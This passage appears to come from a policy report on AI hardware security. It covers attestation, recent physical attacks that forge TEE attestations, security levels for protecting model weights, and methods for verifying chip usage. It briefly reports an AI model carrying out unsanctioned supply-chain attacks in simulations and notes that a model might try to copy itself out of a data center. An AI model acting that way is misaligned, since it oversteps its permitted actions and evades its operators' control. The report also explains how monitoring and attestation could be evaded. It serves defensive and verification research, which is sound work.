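This problem becomes more serious between countries. If two governments agreed to limit certain training runs and wanted to check each other's data centers through attestation, each would probably have to rely on root keys held by companies under the other's jurisdiction. A government that intended to cheat could order a chipmaker to certify modified devices. Inspectors would need independent assurance about the hardware, such as by examining a random sample of chips themselves.

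A match with a reference value shows only that the firmware is on the manufacturer's list. TCG's article acknowledges that hashes offer no meaningful protection if a state forces a cloud provider to install compromised software. It suggests linking each hash to an independent audit, as OCP's S.A.F.E. reports already do for some firmware, or publishing the software with a transparency log. TCG notes that a log does not guarantee that anyone has inspected the software, but it leaves evidence for later inspection.

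The verifier's policy can also make its reference values less informative. A verifier that compares exact hashes must update its list for every new firmware version. *What is PCIe?* describes a simpler policy that checks only the firmware's security version number, which the manufacturer raises when it fixes a serious flaw. This may be enough for an operator that mainly wants to keep out old firmware, but an outside verifier could not distinguish the standard firmware from a special version with the same number.

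Operators also have financial reasons to keep control of the policy. An AI supercomputer needs nearly all its components working, and TCG warns that one false alarm could condemn hardware worth millions of dollars. If an outside verifier's list omitted a legitimate firmware update, thousands of GPUs could fail the check at once. An operator would probably want a grace period for new firmware and a way to dispute failures before it let an outside verifier stop a training run.

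The choice of information to share therefore matters as much as the protocol. TCG's article proposes giving customers a small set of facts, including the device's manufacturer, its serial number and whether it runs the intended software version. Customers could check the manufacturer's certificate themselves, but they would still rely on the operator to tell them which serial numbers and software versions to expect. A regulator could ask for the original signed reports and get the reference values directly from the manufacturers. The existing formats could carry those reports, but none of the specifications gives a regulator the right to receive them.

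## Do these protections hold against someone with physical access?

Today's server TEEs do not reliably withstand someone who can open the machine. Since September 2025, researchers have defeated the TEEs in Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing less than $1,000, and in two cases less than $200. A company renting servers from a cloud provider it trusts can often accept this risk, but an inspector may not be able to, because the people being inspected control the building.

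### What TEE makers exclude

Commercial TEEs protect a customer from the cloud operator's software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's design, explains that the customer must trust AMD's manufacturing, firmware and management of root keys, but nothing else in the cloud. The primer acknowledges that someone who has the running machine and specialized equipment can break the protection. Intel and AMD place such attacks outside their threat models, so the data center has to keep attackers away from the hardware.

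This assumption became more important when TEEs moved from personal computers to servers. Intel's older TEE supported 512 MB of encrypted memory on PCs, while server versions support up to 1 TB. To reach that size, the newer designs gave up some protection against altered or outdated memory, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

For most cloud customers, physical security at the data center makes up for much of this weakness. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centers. A stranger would struggle to reach a server there. Insiders, suppliers and governments that can compel access remain a risk, but a provider caught attacking its own customers would lose a lot of business.

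In usage verification, the operator may want to cheat, and the guards work for the operator. The operator can move a server to a private laboratory, spend months on it and destroy it afterwards. If the operator has its government's support, it may not fear legal consequences.

### Physical attacks since 2025

Four published attacks target server memory. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) credits researchers from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham with a matching report. WireTap and TEE.fail came from overlapping teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed the newest attack, DDRop, in September 2026 (*DDRop*, 2026). In the table, DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory, and SGX is Intel's TEE for single applications.

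| Attack | Affected TEEs | Equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Exposed protected data |
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation signing key |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys |
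| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | $159 in parts | Forged an attested measurement on Intel TDX |

Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts and extracted a key from an Intel server that had every security update. They also extracted a program's signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors, but did not report extracting AMD's attestation keys.

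TEE.fail also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing without breaking into a GPU. The researchers presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as if it were their own, and ran their workload with no TEE protection. This worked because they could forge the CPU's report, which is supposed to tie the GPUs to the same machine as the CPU.

In the DDRop attack, De Meulemeester and colleagues made an Intel processor sign a false measurement without a stolen attestation key, so a virtual machine under their control passed as a trusted one. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief, one-time physical access to the hardware. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks could only read its data.

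Some keys are vulnerable even without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reported a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys in AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. An inspector would therefore need to consider which chip generations to accept, as well as who has physical access to them.

### How the chipmakers replied

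Intel's announcement on *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledged the research and repeated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) took the same position, and AMD planned no mitigations. AMD had given the Battering RAM researchers the same answer a month earlier. Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that an update could not fix the memory encryption in existing processors.

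AMD's threat model limits what the company promises to fix, but AMD sometimes fixes more when a fix is possible. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), AMD classed another attack as physical and out of scope, but still released firmware updates for several generations of server processors.

The chipmakers' decision to exclude physical attacks is reasonable for the product they sell. They designed server TEEs for use in guarded buildings, not to protect customers from the building's owner. But a standard that required "a TEE with attestation" for usage verification would also exclude those attacks unless it added its own physical requirements.

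### Why one extracted key affects other machines

Checking an attestation's signature and measurements does not show whether the signing key is still inside the chip. Chuang and colleagues used a key from one Intel server to certify their own attestation keys, which let them sign reports for any CPU, including one with no TEE running.

A single forged report can be enough to expose the weights, even if all the AI company's other servers are secure. The company's key server would encrypt the weights' decryption key for what looked like a protected virtual machine, and the forger could then read the weights on an ordinary computer. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem on Secret, a blockchain network in which every server held the same master key. They extracted a key from one server and used it to obtain the master key.

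Usage verification can tolerate isolated failures better. Intel's reports contain an identifier for each CPU, so a verifier with a list of the site's CPUs would notice if hundreds of reports came from the same one. To falsify the whole site's records, the operator would need to compromise many machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time for TEE.fail at about 15 minutes. At that rate, one person would need 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks, to compromise 5,000 servers, plus the time to open them. The owner of the servers could do this unnoticed, though an outside thief could hardly do so.

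### What revocation can repair

A chipmaker can revoke a compromised key by adding its certificate to a public list of certificates that verifiers should reject. After the TEE.fail researchers set up an automated service that issued fake attestations with a genuine key, Intel updated its list and asked verifiers to download a version issued after November 9, 2025, which was 12 days after the attack became public. A verifier with an older copy would still accept the fakes, and the sample checking tool that came with the service had an older copy.

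Intel could revoke this key because the researchers had made its misuse public. An operator cheating on a treaty would keep its extracted keys secret, and the verifier would have no obvious reason to suspect a forged report. Revoking a key also cannot recover copied weights. If an inspector relies on months of signed usage records and then learns that the signing key was stolen, all the records signed with it are in doubt, unless someone outside the operator's control stored copies of them before the theft.

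An honest operator can reset an Intel server to generate a new identity, but the memory weakness remains, and someone with access could attack the machine again. DDRop poses a further problem because the key never leaves the chip. The chipmaker could revoke the affected processor's certificate, but only after someone found out which processor had signed a false measurement.

### Tying a chip to a known owner or place

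One proposed remedy makes attestation show whose data center a chip is in. Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, a cloud provider records each server's identity and signs a statement that it owns the server. The verifier checks that this identity matches the one in the server's attestation. A forger with a server at home would lack the provider's signature.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out a format for these statements. All three authors work at Intel, and their text is an Internet-Draft, which the IETF has not approved as a standard. The software is also at an early stage. Intel has released the first version of a tool that extracts the server identities, according to a post on the company's forum (Benny_Intel, *Platform Ownership Endorsements*).

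Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compare Intel's scheme with Data Center Execution Assurance, which they helped develop. That scheme links the CPU's attestation to a TPM that the infrastructure owner vouches for and also checks the software beneath the virtual machine, but it is harder to integrate than Intel's. Both schemes depend on the provider's inventory, and Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could remove an endorsed server from the building while its endorsement remained valid.

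This weakness is serious for usage verification because the provider would be vouching for itself. An inspector could keep the inventory instead, recording each chip's identity on site and accepting reports only from those chips. Chuang and colleagues mention a similar list of approved CPUs in known secure locations, which some blockchain projects are already building. The inspector would still need a way to detect that a server had left the building or been opened.

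Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two safeguards for the part of the Private Cloud Compute service that runs on Google's cloud. The first is a permanent record of all the hardware. The second is attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, which Apple requires for components that could leak users' data if compromised. One stolen key should not be enough to impersonate such a server.

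### Stronger memory protection

Better memory encryption would encrypt the same data differently on each write and let the processor detect outdated contents. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel's older consumer TEE already varied its encryption on every write and resisted this kind of attack. Server chips would need a new encryption engine, and Chuang and colleagues say providing the older TEE's guarantees for very large memories requires more research. Servers already in use would stay vulnerable until their owners replaced them.

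The processors in these attacks would apparently satisfy the S.O.L.I.D. rule on encrypted memory. A stricter rule would have to name the properties they lack, such as protection against outdated data, and chipmakers would need several years' notice to design them in.

### Seals, cameras and inspections

An enclosure can respond to tampering or only show that it happened. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) argues that evidence of tampering is enough for verifying past use, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. If the hardware must also enforce rules on future use, the enclosure should permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker gets in. Otherwise, an operator willing to be caught could break the seal and keep using the accelerator.

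Inspectors would not have to open every server. If the operator has tampered with a fraction p of the devices and inspectors check n at random, their chance of finding at least one is approximately:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an operator has tampered with 400 of the 40,000 GPUs at a site (1%), a random check of 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. That chance falls to 78% if inspectors recognize only half of the altered devices they examine. If the operator has altered only one GPU, the check has less than a 1% chance of including it. Sampling therefore suits limits on large training runs much better than it suits weight security, where one compromised machine may be enough to steal the weights.

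Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, similarly recommends tamper evidence of the kind used in nuclear inspections rather than trying to make hardware tamper-proof. Tamper-evident seals matter because De Meulemeester and colleagues' device takes only minutes to install. An inspector might not find it on the day of a visit, but a broken seal would show that someone had opened the server earlier.

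Data-center staff also open servers for legitimate repairs. Cameras such as those Aarne proposed could show whether a technician replaced a failed part or attached something else, and an inspector could reseal the server afterwards. The operator would need to protect confidential details in the footage, and the inspector would need to be sure the operator had not edited it. Neither S.O.L.I.D. nor the attestation protocols from TCG, DMTF, PCI-SIG and the IETF specify this combination of seals, cameras and inspections.

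### How other industries grade physical protection

Standards bodies have solved part of this problem for smaller devices. FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for hardware and software that handles cryptographic keys, has four levels. For physical security, level 1 requires ordinary production-grade parts, and level 2 adds visible evidence of tampering. At level 3, a device must erase its unprotected keys if someone opens a cover or door. At level 4, it must also detect break-in attempts from any direction. Accredited laboratories test each product before NIST and its Canadian partner issue a certificate.

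The payment industry certifies the terminals where customers enter card PINs. Laboratories attack a terminal and score the effort on factors such as time, expertise and equipment. The terminal passes only if every feasible attack would take more effort than a set threshold. This approach suits the TEE attacks well, because a fall in equipment costs from $170,000 to $159 would lower the score even if the product had not changed.

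OCP could cite a FIPS 140-3 level for an accelerator's root of trust without writing any physical tests. This would give S.A.F.E. reviews the pass mark they lack. Chipmakers can also build stronger protection for customers who ask for it. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips for security-critical systems, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. However, these chips are for embedded devices and are not data-center processors.

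Certifying only the root of trust would not have stopped the four memory attacks, because the memory lay outside it. The protected boundary would have to contain the CPU and its memory, and for AI work probably the accelerators and the links between them. Cooling would be harder than in a payment terminal, which produces little heat, because an accelerator can draw more than a kilowatt and needs constant cooling. Petrie and Aarne also want few false alarms. As a rough guide, they suggest that developers might accept 1–2% in extra cost under normal conditions, or 5% to satisfy a regulation.

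## Could these standards require protection for model weights?

An AI company protecting its own weights has an advantage over an inspector checking someone else's data center, because the guards usually share the company's goals. Good physical security can make up for some of the weaknesses in today's TEEs. Standards bodies could require most of the other hardware protections. Several groups published drafts or specifications in 2026, but none are binding yet.

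### RAND's five security levels

The usual vocabulary comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways to attack an AI company and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one. They then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a company could probably stop:

| Level | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
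| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

An SL5 attacker is roughly equivalent to 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and can use a state's existing infrastructure. No auditor can stage such an attack to test a data center. Nevo and colleagues therefore suggested preliminary protections for each security level, and later groups have tried to turn them into testable requirements.

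The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading AI companies at about SL3, but this is an outside estimate that is not based on an audit.

### AI as an attacker

RAND's scale assumes that skilled attacks need a lot of people, time or money. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) weaken this assumption. AISI uses simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to measure whether an AI model can carry out a whole attack without human help. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos became the first model to complete all of AISI's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

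The simulations are easier than a real attack in some ways. Experts build each range with a chain of vulnerabilities for the model to exploit, and the attack starts with the intruder already on the network. AISI acknowledges that the ranges have no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts, so a model does not need to avoid detection. Completing them does not show that a model could copy terabytes of weights out of a building unnoticed.

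Still, AI's cyber capabilities have improved quickly. AISI estimated in November 2025 that they were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, although The Decoder notes that this may have been a one-time jump. A criminal gang might soon have hacking skills reserved for states on RAND's scale, although it would still lack a state's spies and legal powers.

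This makes hardware protection more valuable. If an attacker can easily take over a server's operating system, the weights need protections that still work after the takeover.

### What the 2026 documents ask for

The Foundation for American Innovation looked for gaps in existing standards by applying them to a data center where a single company trains frontier models. It found three that matter for hardware:

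- **Checkpoints.** Developers save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and existing standards do not sufficiently cover access to it.
- **Management controllers.** An attacker who compromises the baseboard management controllers, or the systems that manage firmware and networks, could spread through the whole cluster.
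- **Accelerator networks.** Ordinary security tools inspect traffic at fixed points, but the networks between accelerators have no such points, and their traffic is too heavy for many monitoring methods.

NIST's draft, SP 800-239, does not set hardware requirements to close these gaps. Guo and Tomlinson recommend hardware roots of trust and confidential computing, and intend their analysis as groundwork for later guidelines. The public comment period closed on September 25, 2026, and NIST does not appear to have issued a revision since. NIST has a separate project, now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), to write overlays for AI systems.

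The most demanding text is a preliminary draft (version 0.1) of an overlay for SL5, which adds 43 controls to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, whose participants include AI companies, chip providers and data-center operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

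The overlay allows direct access to the most sensitive weights only inside "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. An accelerator in an enclave must:

- prove its identity and firmware through attestation;
- keep its keys where the host computer cannot reach them;
- block the host from reading sensitive memory;
- encrypt traffic to other accelerators;
- run only signed code;
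- resist or detect tampering wherever it holds unencrypted data.

The overlay also requires shielded racks that reduce electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels (a factor of 10 billion in power), because emissions can reveal secrets. ASHRAE could help specify how to cool such racks, but most of the overlay is outside its scope.

A standard for SL3 is also in progress. NIST (2026) lists a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre called "RAND SL3 Standard" in its agenda for a July workshop, but the agenda doesn't include the standard's requirements. A standard meant to stop criminals and insiders could probably rely more on existing products than one meant to stop states, which would make it easier for industry to accept.

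ETSI is a European standards body that began in telecommunications. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) requires ("shall") platforms to have secure boot and isolated environments for processing models, and requires manufacturers to disable debugging ports before delivery. It only recommends ("should") protecting the connection between the CPU and the accelerator.

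The documents differ most on four protections that a hardware standard could plausibly require:

| Protection | NIST draft | SL5 overlay | ETSI specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted accelerator memory | Suggests confidential computing | Requires memory isolation and tamper protection | Requires isolated processing |
| Keys released only after attestation | Suggests hardware roots of trust | Requires accelerators to support attestation | Recommends decryption only on designated accelerators |
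| Hardware limits on outbound data | Says some sites can limit traffic at gateways | Requires a hardware limit | Recommends monitoring and controlling traffic |
| Isolated management controllers | Describes the threats | Has no specific control | Prohibits remote access to root accounts |

Neither the overlay nor ETSI's specification estimates how much performance its requirements would cost.

### Encrypted accelerator memory

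OCP is the best venue for a rule protecting model weights, because S.O.L.I.D. already requires accelerators to encrypt system memory. A revision could state that this requirement includes the high-bandwidth memory that holds the weights.

But encryption may not be essential. Thiergart and colleagues expect weights to be unencrypted in the accelerator during computation and rely on isolation and tamper protection instead. High-bandwidth memory shares a package with the processor, so it would be harder for an attacker to reach than ordinary server memory. Encryption would still help when an accelerator passes from one customer to another. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a GPU may not fully clear its memory between jobs, but any leftover data would be unreadable if it were encrypted and the chip had discarded the old key.

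A more serious gap is that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the CPU's TEE to isolate their memory, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Someone who breaks the CPU's protection might therefore also reach the weights on the GPU. The overlay requires the accelerator to control its own isolation, even if an attacker fully controls the host. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, works this way and does not require a trusted CPU.

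Encrypting this memory could slow down an AI service because models often reload their weights from memory to produce each token, a short piece of text. If encryption reduced memory bandwidth by 2%, a job limited by memory speed would slow by about 2%. Across a 40,000-GPU site, that would be like losing 800 GPUs. NVIDIA claims that confidential inference can reach 98% of normal speed, which implies a similar loss, but that figure is a best case and does not isolate the slowdown from encrypting memory.

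### Keys released only after attestation

The protocols for this check largely exist, but none of them requires the key server to refuse a machine that fails. A NIST overlay could place that requirement on the AI company, which normally controls the key server. TCG and the IETF could make compliance easier by agreeing on one report format for all brands of chip.

ETSI recommends "hardware-bound decryption", under which only a platform with a designated accelerator can decrypt a model. It could also make this a requirement by changing "should" to "shall", but the rule would still need to make decryption depend on the accelerator's measurements, because the right accelerator might be running the wrong firmware.

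Checkpoints need the same protection. If a storage administrator can fetch the key to a checkpoint, a thief with that administrator's access can steal the weights without attacking the GPUs. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system. A standard could go further by requiring that checkpoint keys be released only to machines that pass attestation, so that a copied file couldn't be decrypted on other machines.

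The check happens when a machine starts or loads the weights, so it should have little effect on speed afterwards, but it could affect reliability more. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily, sometimes hourly. Every replacement machine would need a key before it could join the training run, so an outage at the key server could stop the whole run. On a 40,000-GPU site, each hour of waiting would waste 40,000 GPU-hours. Operators would need backup key servers, and each backup would be another target for thieves.

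### Hardware limits on outbound data

Model weights are much larger than most secrets. IAPS points out that nobody can memorize a terabyte of numbers or pass it on in conversation, and that such a large file is hard to smuggle out over a network. The SL5 overlay uses this by requiring hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave, even if an attacker controls all the software inside:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ outbound data rate

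At 100 gigabits a second, a thief could copy one terabyte in 80 seconds. Making the same theft take a year would require limiting outbound data to about 32 kilobytes a second. At roughly four bytes per token, that allows about 8,000 tokens a second, enough to serve about 160 people at 50 tokens a second each. A company could run an internal research model under this limit, but not a public chatbot with millions of users.

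A thief could also store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which would lower the model's quality somewhat but make the file four times smaller and cut the copying time from a year to three months. If ten enclaves held the same weights, a thief inside all of them could take a different tenth from each and finish the full-size copy in about five weeks. A standard should therefore base the limit on the smallest useful copy of the model and apply it to all the enclaves combined.

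Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. They suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers or sending out only summaries. They do not specify the limit, so an auditor could not yet test compliance.

NIST could require a limit on outbound data rates through an overlay to SP 800-53, which already has a control on preventing data theft. OCP could specify the device that enforces the limit, and a laboratory could test the device by trying to send data faster than the limit allows.

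The limit would make training across several sites much harder, though it would not slow computation inside an enclave. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables to train models across sites. The overlay prohibits direct connections between enclaves and requires any transfer above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative workaround in which couriers carry training updates between sites once a day.

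RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a stricter design for running finished models. It divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as specified. RAND says companies could build such sites today with proven technology, but the software would be fixed and connections limited, so the sites would not suit developers who change their code every day. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

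### Isolated management controllers

A limit on the main network would achieve little if thieves could send weights out another way. IAPS warns that they could use the management network, which connects the baseboard management controllers. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses in these controllers, including leaked passwords and flaws that give outsiders full remote access. From a compromised controller, an attacker may be able to move into the server itself.

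The Foundation for American Innovation recommends giving the management network the highest level of protection and separating it from other networks. The first version of the SL5 overlay has no security control specifically for these controllers, but the complete version will build on existing government baselines that may cover them.

NIST could require a separate network for the server's management controller in an overlay, OCP could specify a physically separate port for it on the server board, and DMTF could restrict what administrators can do through Redfish. A testable rule might read, "The controller shall have no network route to the internet, and two people shall approve any firmware change." An auditor could test this by trying to connect to the controller from the internet and to install firmware with only one person's approval.

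The controllers cannot be completely isolated because administrators still need to reach them. Attestation would provide a second defense. If an attacker used a controller to install altered firmware on a GPU, the GPU's measurements would change and the key server could refuse to release the weights.

These controllers do not process AI workloads, so isolating them should not slow the accelerators. Repairs might take longer, though, especially at night if a second person had to approve each firmware change.

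### Why weight protection has the best prospects

The companies that vote on hardware standards have a stronger interest in protecting weights than in verifying usage. AI developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars creating a leading model, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" in shared data centers, where users want to protect their data, model owners their weights, and operators their infrastructure. Isolated memory and attestation help all three groups, so a chipmaker can sell these features to many customers.

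The US government's AI Action Plan also calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national program that would include hardware security, partly to protect America's "strategic AI assets".

Enforcement is also simpler because a developer can refuse to send its weights to a machine that fails attestation, without waiting for a regulator or a treaty.

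AI companies can support the goal without being willing to pay for it now. The SL5 Task Force wants them to be able to reach SL5 within six months of choosing to do so, which leaves the choice to them. Thiergart and colleagues thank security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI in the overlay's acknowledgments, but note that this does not imply those leaders endorse everything in it.

### Insiders, software flaws and slow chips

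Hardware cannot detect whether an authorized employee has bad intentions. The SL5 overlay therefore requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, and a key split between them can enforce this rule. The overlay also requires background checks, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to stop a state's agents. They suggest companies may need government help.

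Contractors add to this risk. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. An attacker with access to a model can imitate it without copying its weights, by sending it enough questions and training another model on the answers, a method known as distillation. Protecting the weights does not prevent distillation or protect research ideas, which RAND considers far harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads.

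AI models can themselves be insiders. In AISI's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models did. The SL5 overlay notes that a model might try to copy itself out of the data center. Its outbound limits would help, but the first version has no measures specific to this threat.

Attestation identifies code but does not show that it is safe, so software flaws are still a problem. Thiergart and colleagues describe "composition attacks", in which an attacker who controls the host can leak the weights by running approved, individually harmless operations in a particular order. They suggest that firmware could accept only approved sequences, or that developers could merge many small operations into a few larger ones and check those for leaks. They leave open whether either approach can support normal training and research.

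New chips also take years to develop. Chipmakers must settle a security feature before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory, and Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to state their needs well before then. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, but does not know whether suitable accelerators will be available by then. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that on the current path SL5 will probably arrive too late, after AI can already automate AI research. Operators could adopt outbound limits and separate management networks in the meantime, because neither needs a new accelerator.

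## Could these standards prove how AI chips are used?

Standards for proving to outsiders how a company uses its chips are much less developed than standards for protecting its model weights. Attestation covers a chip's firmware, so other methods have to provide evidence of what the chip computed over the following months.

### Four claims an outsider might check

The easiest claim to prove is which model produced a single answer. A customer who pays for one model may want evidence that the provider did not substitute a cheaper one. A signed record could link the request and the answer to a hash of the model's weights. Someone with a trusted copy of the model can also check the answer directly. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that compares each token of the output with what the trusted copy predicts from the same random seed. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect that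 a provider had compressed the model to 4 bits per weight.

An inspector has to observe a cluster to tell whether it is training a model or answering requests, but may not need access to its data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that a classifier could identify training from the electric current GPUs draw, with 97% accuracy on model families it was not trained on. An operator might still disguise training in a way the classifier's designers did not anticipate.

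To verify a limit on training compute, the inspector also has to add up the operations of thousands of chips over months, without counting any twice, and link them all to the same model.

The hardest claim to prove is that the operator has declared everything. Signed records can show that a job took place, but records alone can't show that there were no other jobs. Baker and colleagues distinguish between known and unknown clusters. On known clusters, the inspector has to know how many chips there are and account for nearly all their time. Unknown clusters produce no records, so finding them depends on inspections, intelligence work and tracking chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Inspectors might therefore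 have to monitor fairly small data centers.

Many useful checks do not need this last claim. For example, a customer checking one answer can ignore the provider's other chips. But enforcing a cap on the size of training runs depends on it, because a violator would leave the forbidden run out of its declaration.

### Certificates signed by the chip

A workload certificate is a signed statement of what a chip did, for example that certain code and data produced a certain model. Baker and colleagues outline how accelerators could issue them:

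1. The operator loads a job with a declaration in a fixed format. It states whether the job is training or inference and which parts of memory will hold the weights and data.
2. The chip's system software, which secure boot stops the operator from replacing, examines the code and data to check the declaration.
3. The software checks whether the job follows the agreed rules, or signs a log so that an inspector can check later inside a TEE.
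4. The chip signs the certificate and adds one to a counter in secure storage.
5. The inspector collects the certificates and compares their number with the counter.

Nobody has solved the second step. Weights are numbers, so an operator could hide the results of a secret training run inside output that looks harmless. The software could look for typical patterns, such as chips repeatedly combining their weight updates during training, but an operator would try to imitate or conceal them.

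The counter helps the inspector check that no certificates are missing. If it reads 10,412 and the operator presents 10,400 certificates, 12 are missing. But it counts only jobs that ran under the approved software. Baker and colleagues suggest another counter that advances whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware.

Certificates could also record how many GPU-hours each job used. A site with 40,000 GPUs has 28.8 million GPU-hours in 30 days. If its certificates account for 27 million, the remaining 1.8 million equal 2,500 GPUs running for all 30 days. The operator would have to show that GPUs were idle or broken during those hours.

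An operator might also mix certified chips with modified ones that exchange data without recording it. To prevent this, each certified chip would have to check the chips it communicates with.

Working prototypes are narrower than this plan. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) describes a monitor inside a confidential virtual machine that links a program's inputs and outputs in a hardware-signed report. Verifying a large training run would require linking such reports across thousands of accelerators.

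If existing chips are too insecure to provide reliable evidence of how they are used, replacing them would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million of NVIDIA's older H100 GPUs, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. This is a strong reason to consider methods that don't require changing the chips.

### Re-running a random sample

An inspector can instead let the operator keep its own records, then re-run a few of the recorded jobs on trusted machines. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes how this might work between rival states. Devices called network taps would copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers and calculate hashes of it. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data.

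Later, the inspector would choose some hashes at random. The operator would have to load the matching data into an isolated set of machines on site. Those machines would check that the data matched the hashes, re-run the job and compare the results. Only the verdict would leave the building. Because the inspector already held the hashes, the operator could not rewrite a record after learning it was in the sample.

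A site with billions of records could commit to all of them with a single hash by using a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each record, then combines the hashes in pairs:

parent hash = Hash(left hash || right hash)

The operator repeats this until one hash remains and sends that hash to the inspector. To prove later that a record was in the tree, the operator reveals the record and one neighboring hash from each level. If the tree holds a million records, each proof needs about 20 neighboring hashes.

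The formula for finding tampered devices applies here too. If a fraction f of the records is false, n random checks have a 1 − (1 − f)^n chance of catching at least one:

| Random checks | 1% of records false | 0.1% of records false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

If a fraction f of the records are false, the inspector needs roughly 3 ÷ f random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. This makes sampling practical at a large site, but its usefulness depends on the rule being enforced. Suppose each record at NVIDIA's 40,000-GPU Vera Rubin site covers the same amount of chip time. False records for 1% of that time could hide the work of 400 GPUs. NVIDIA's figures imply a peak of 4 × 10^15 operations a second per GPU, so at 40% utilization the 400 would need about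 five years to perform 10^26 operations. A few hundred checks would therefore be enough to enforce a limit of 10^26 operations at one site.

They would be much less useful for policing individual requests. The working draft estimates that a fleet of 200,000 GPUs might handle 17 billion requests a day. If 3,000 checks found nothing wrong, up to 0.1% of requests, or 17 million a day, could still break the rules. That would be too many for a rule against helping anyone build a biological weapon.

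### Complete records and exact results

The formula covers only the records the inspector can sample. If a chip ran a job that left no record, sampling would not find it, however many records the inspector checked. Inspectors therefore also need a reliable count of the site's chips and their working hours.

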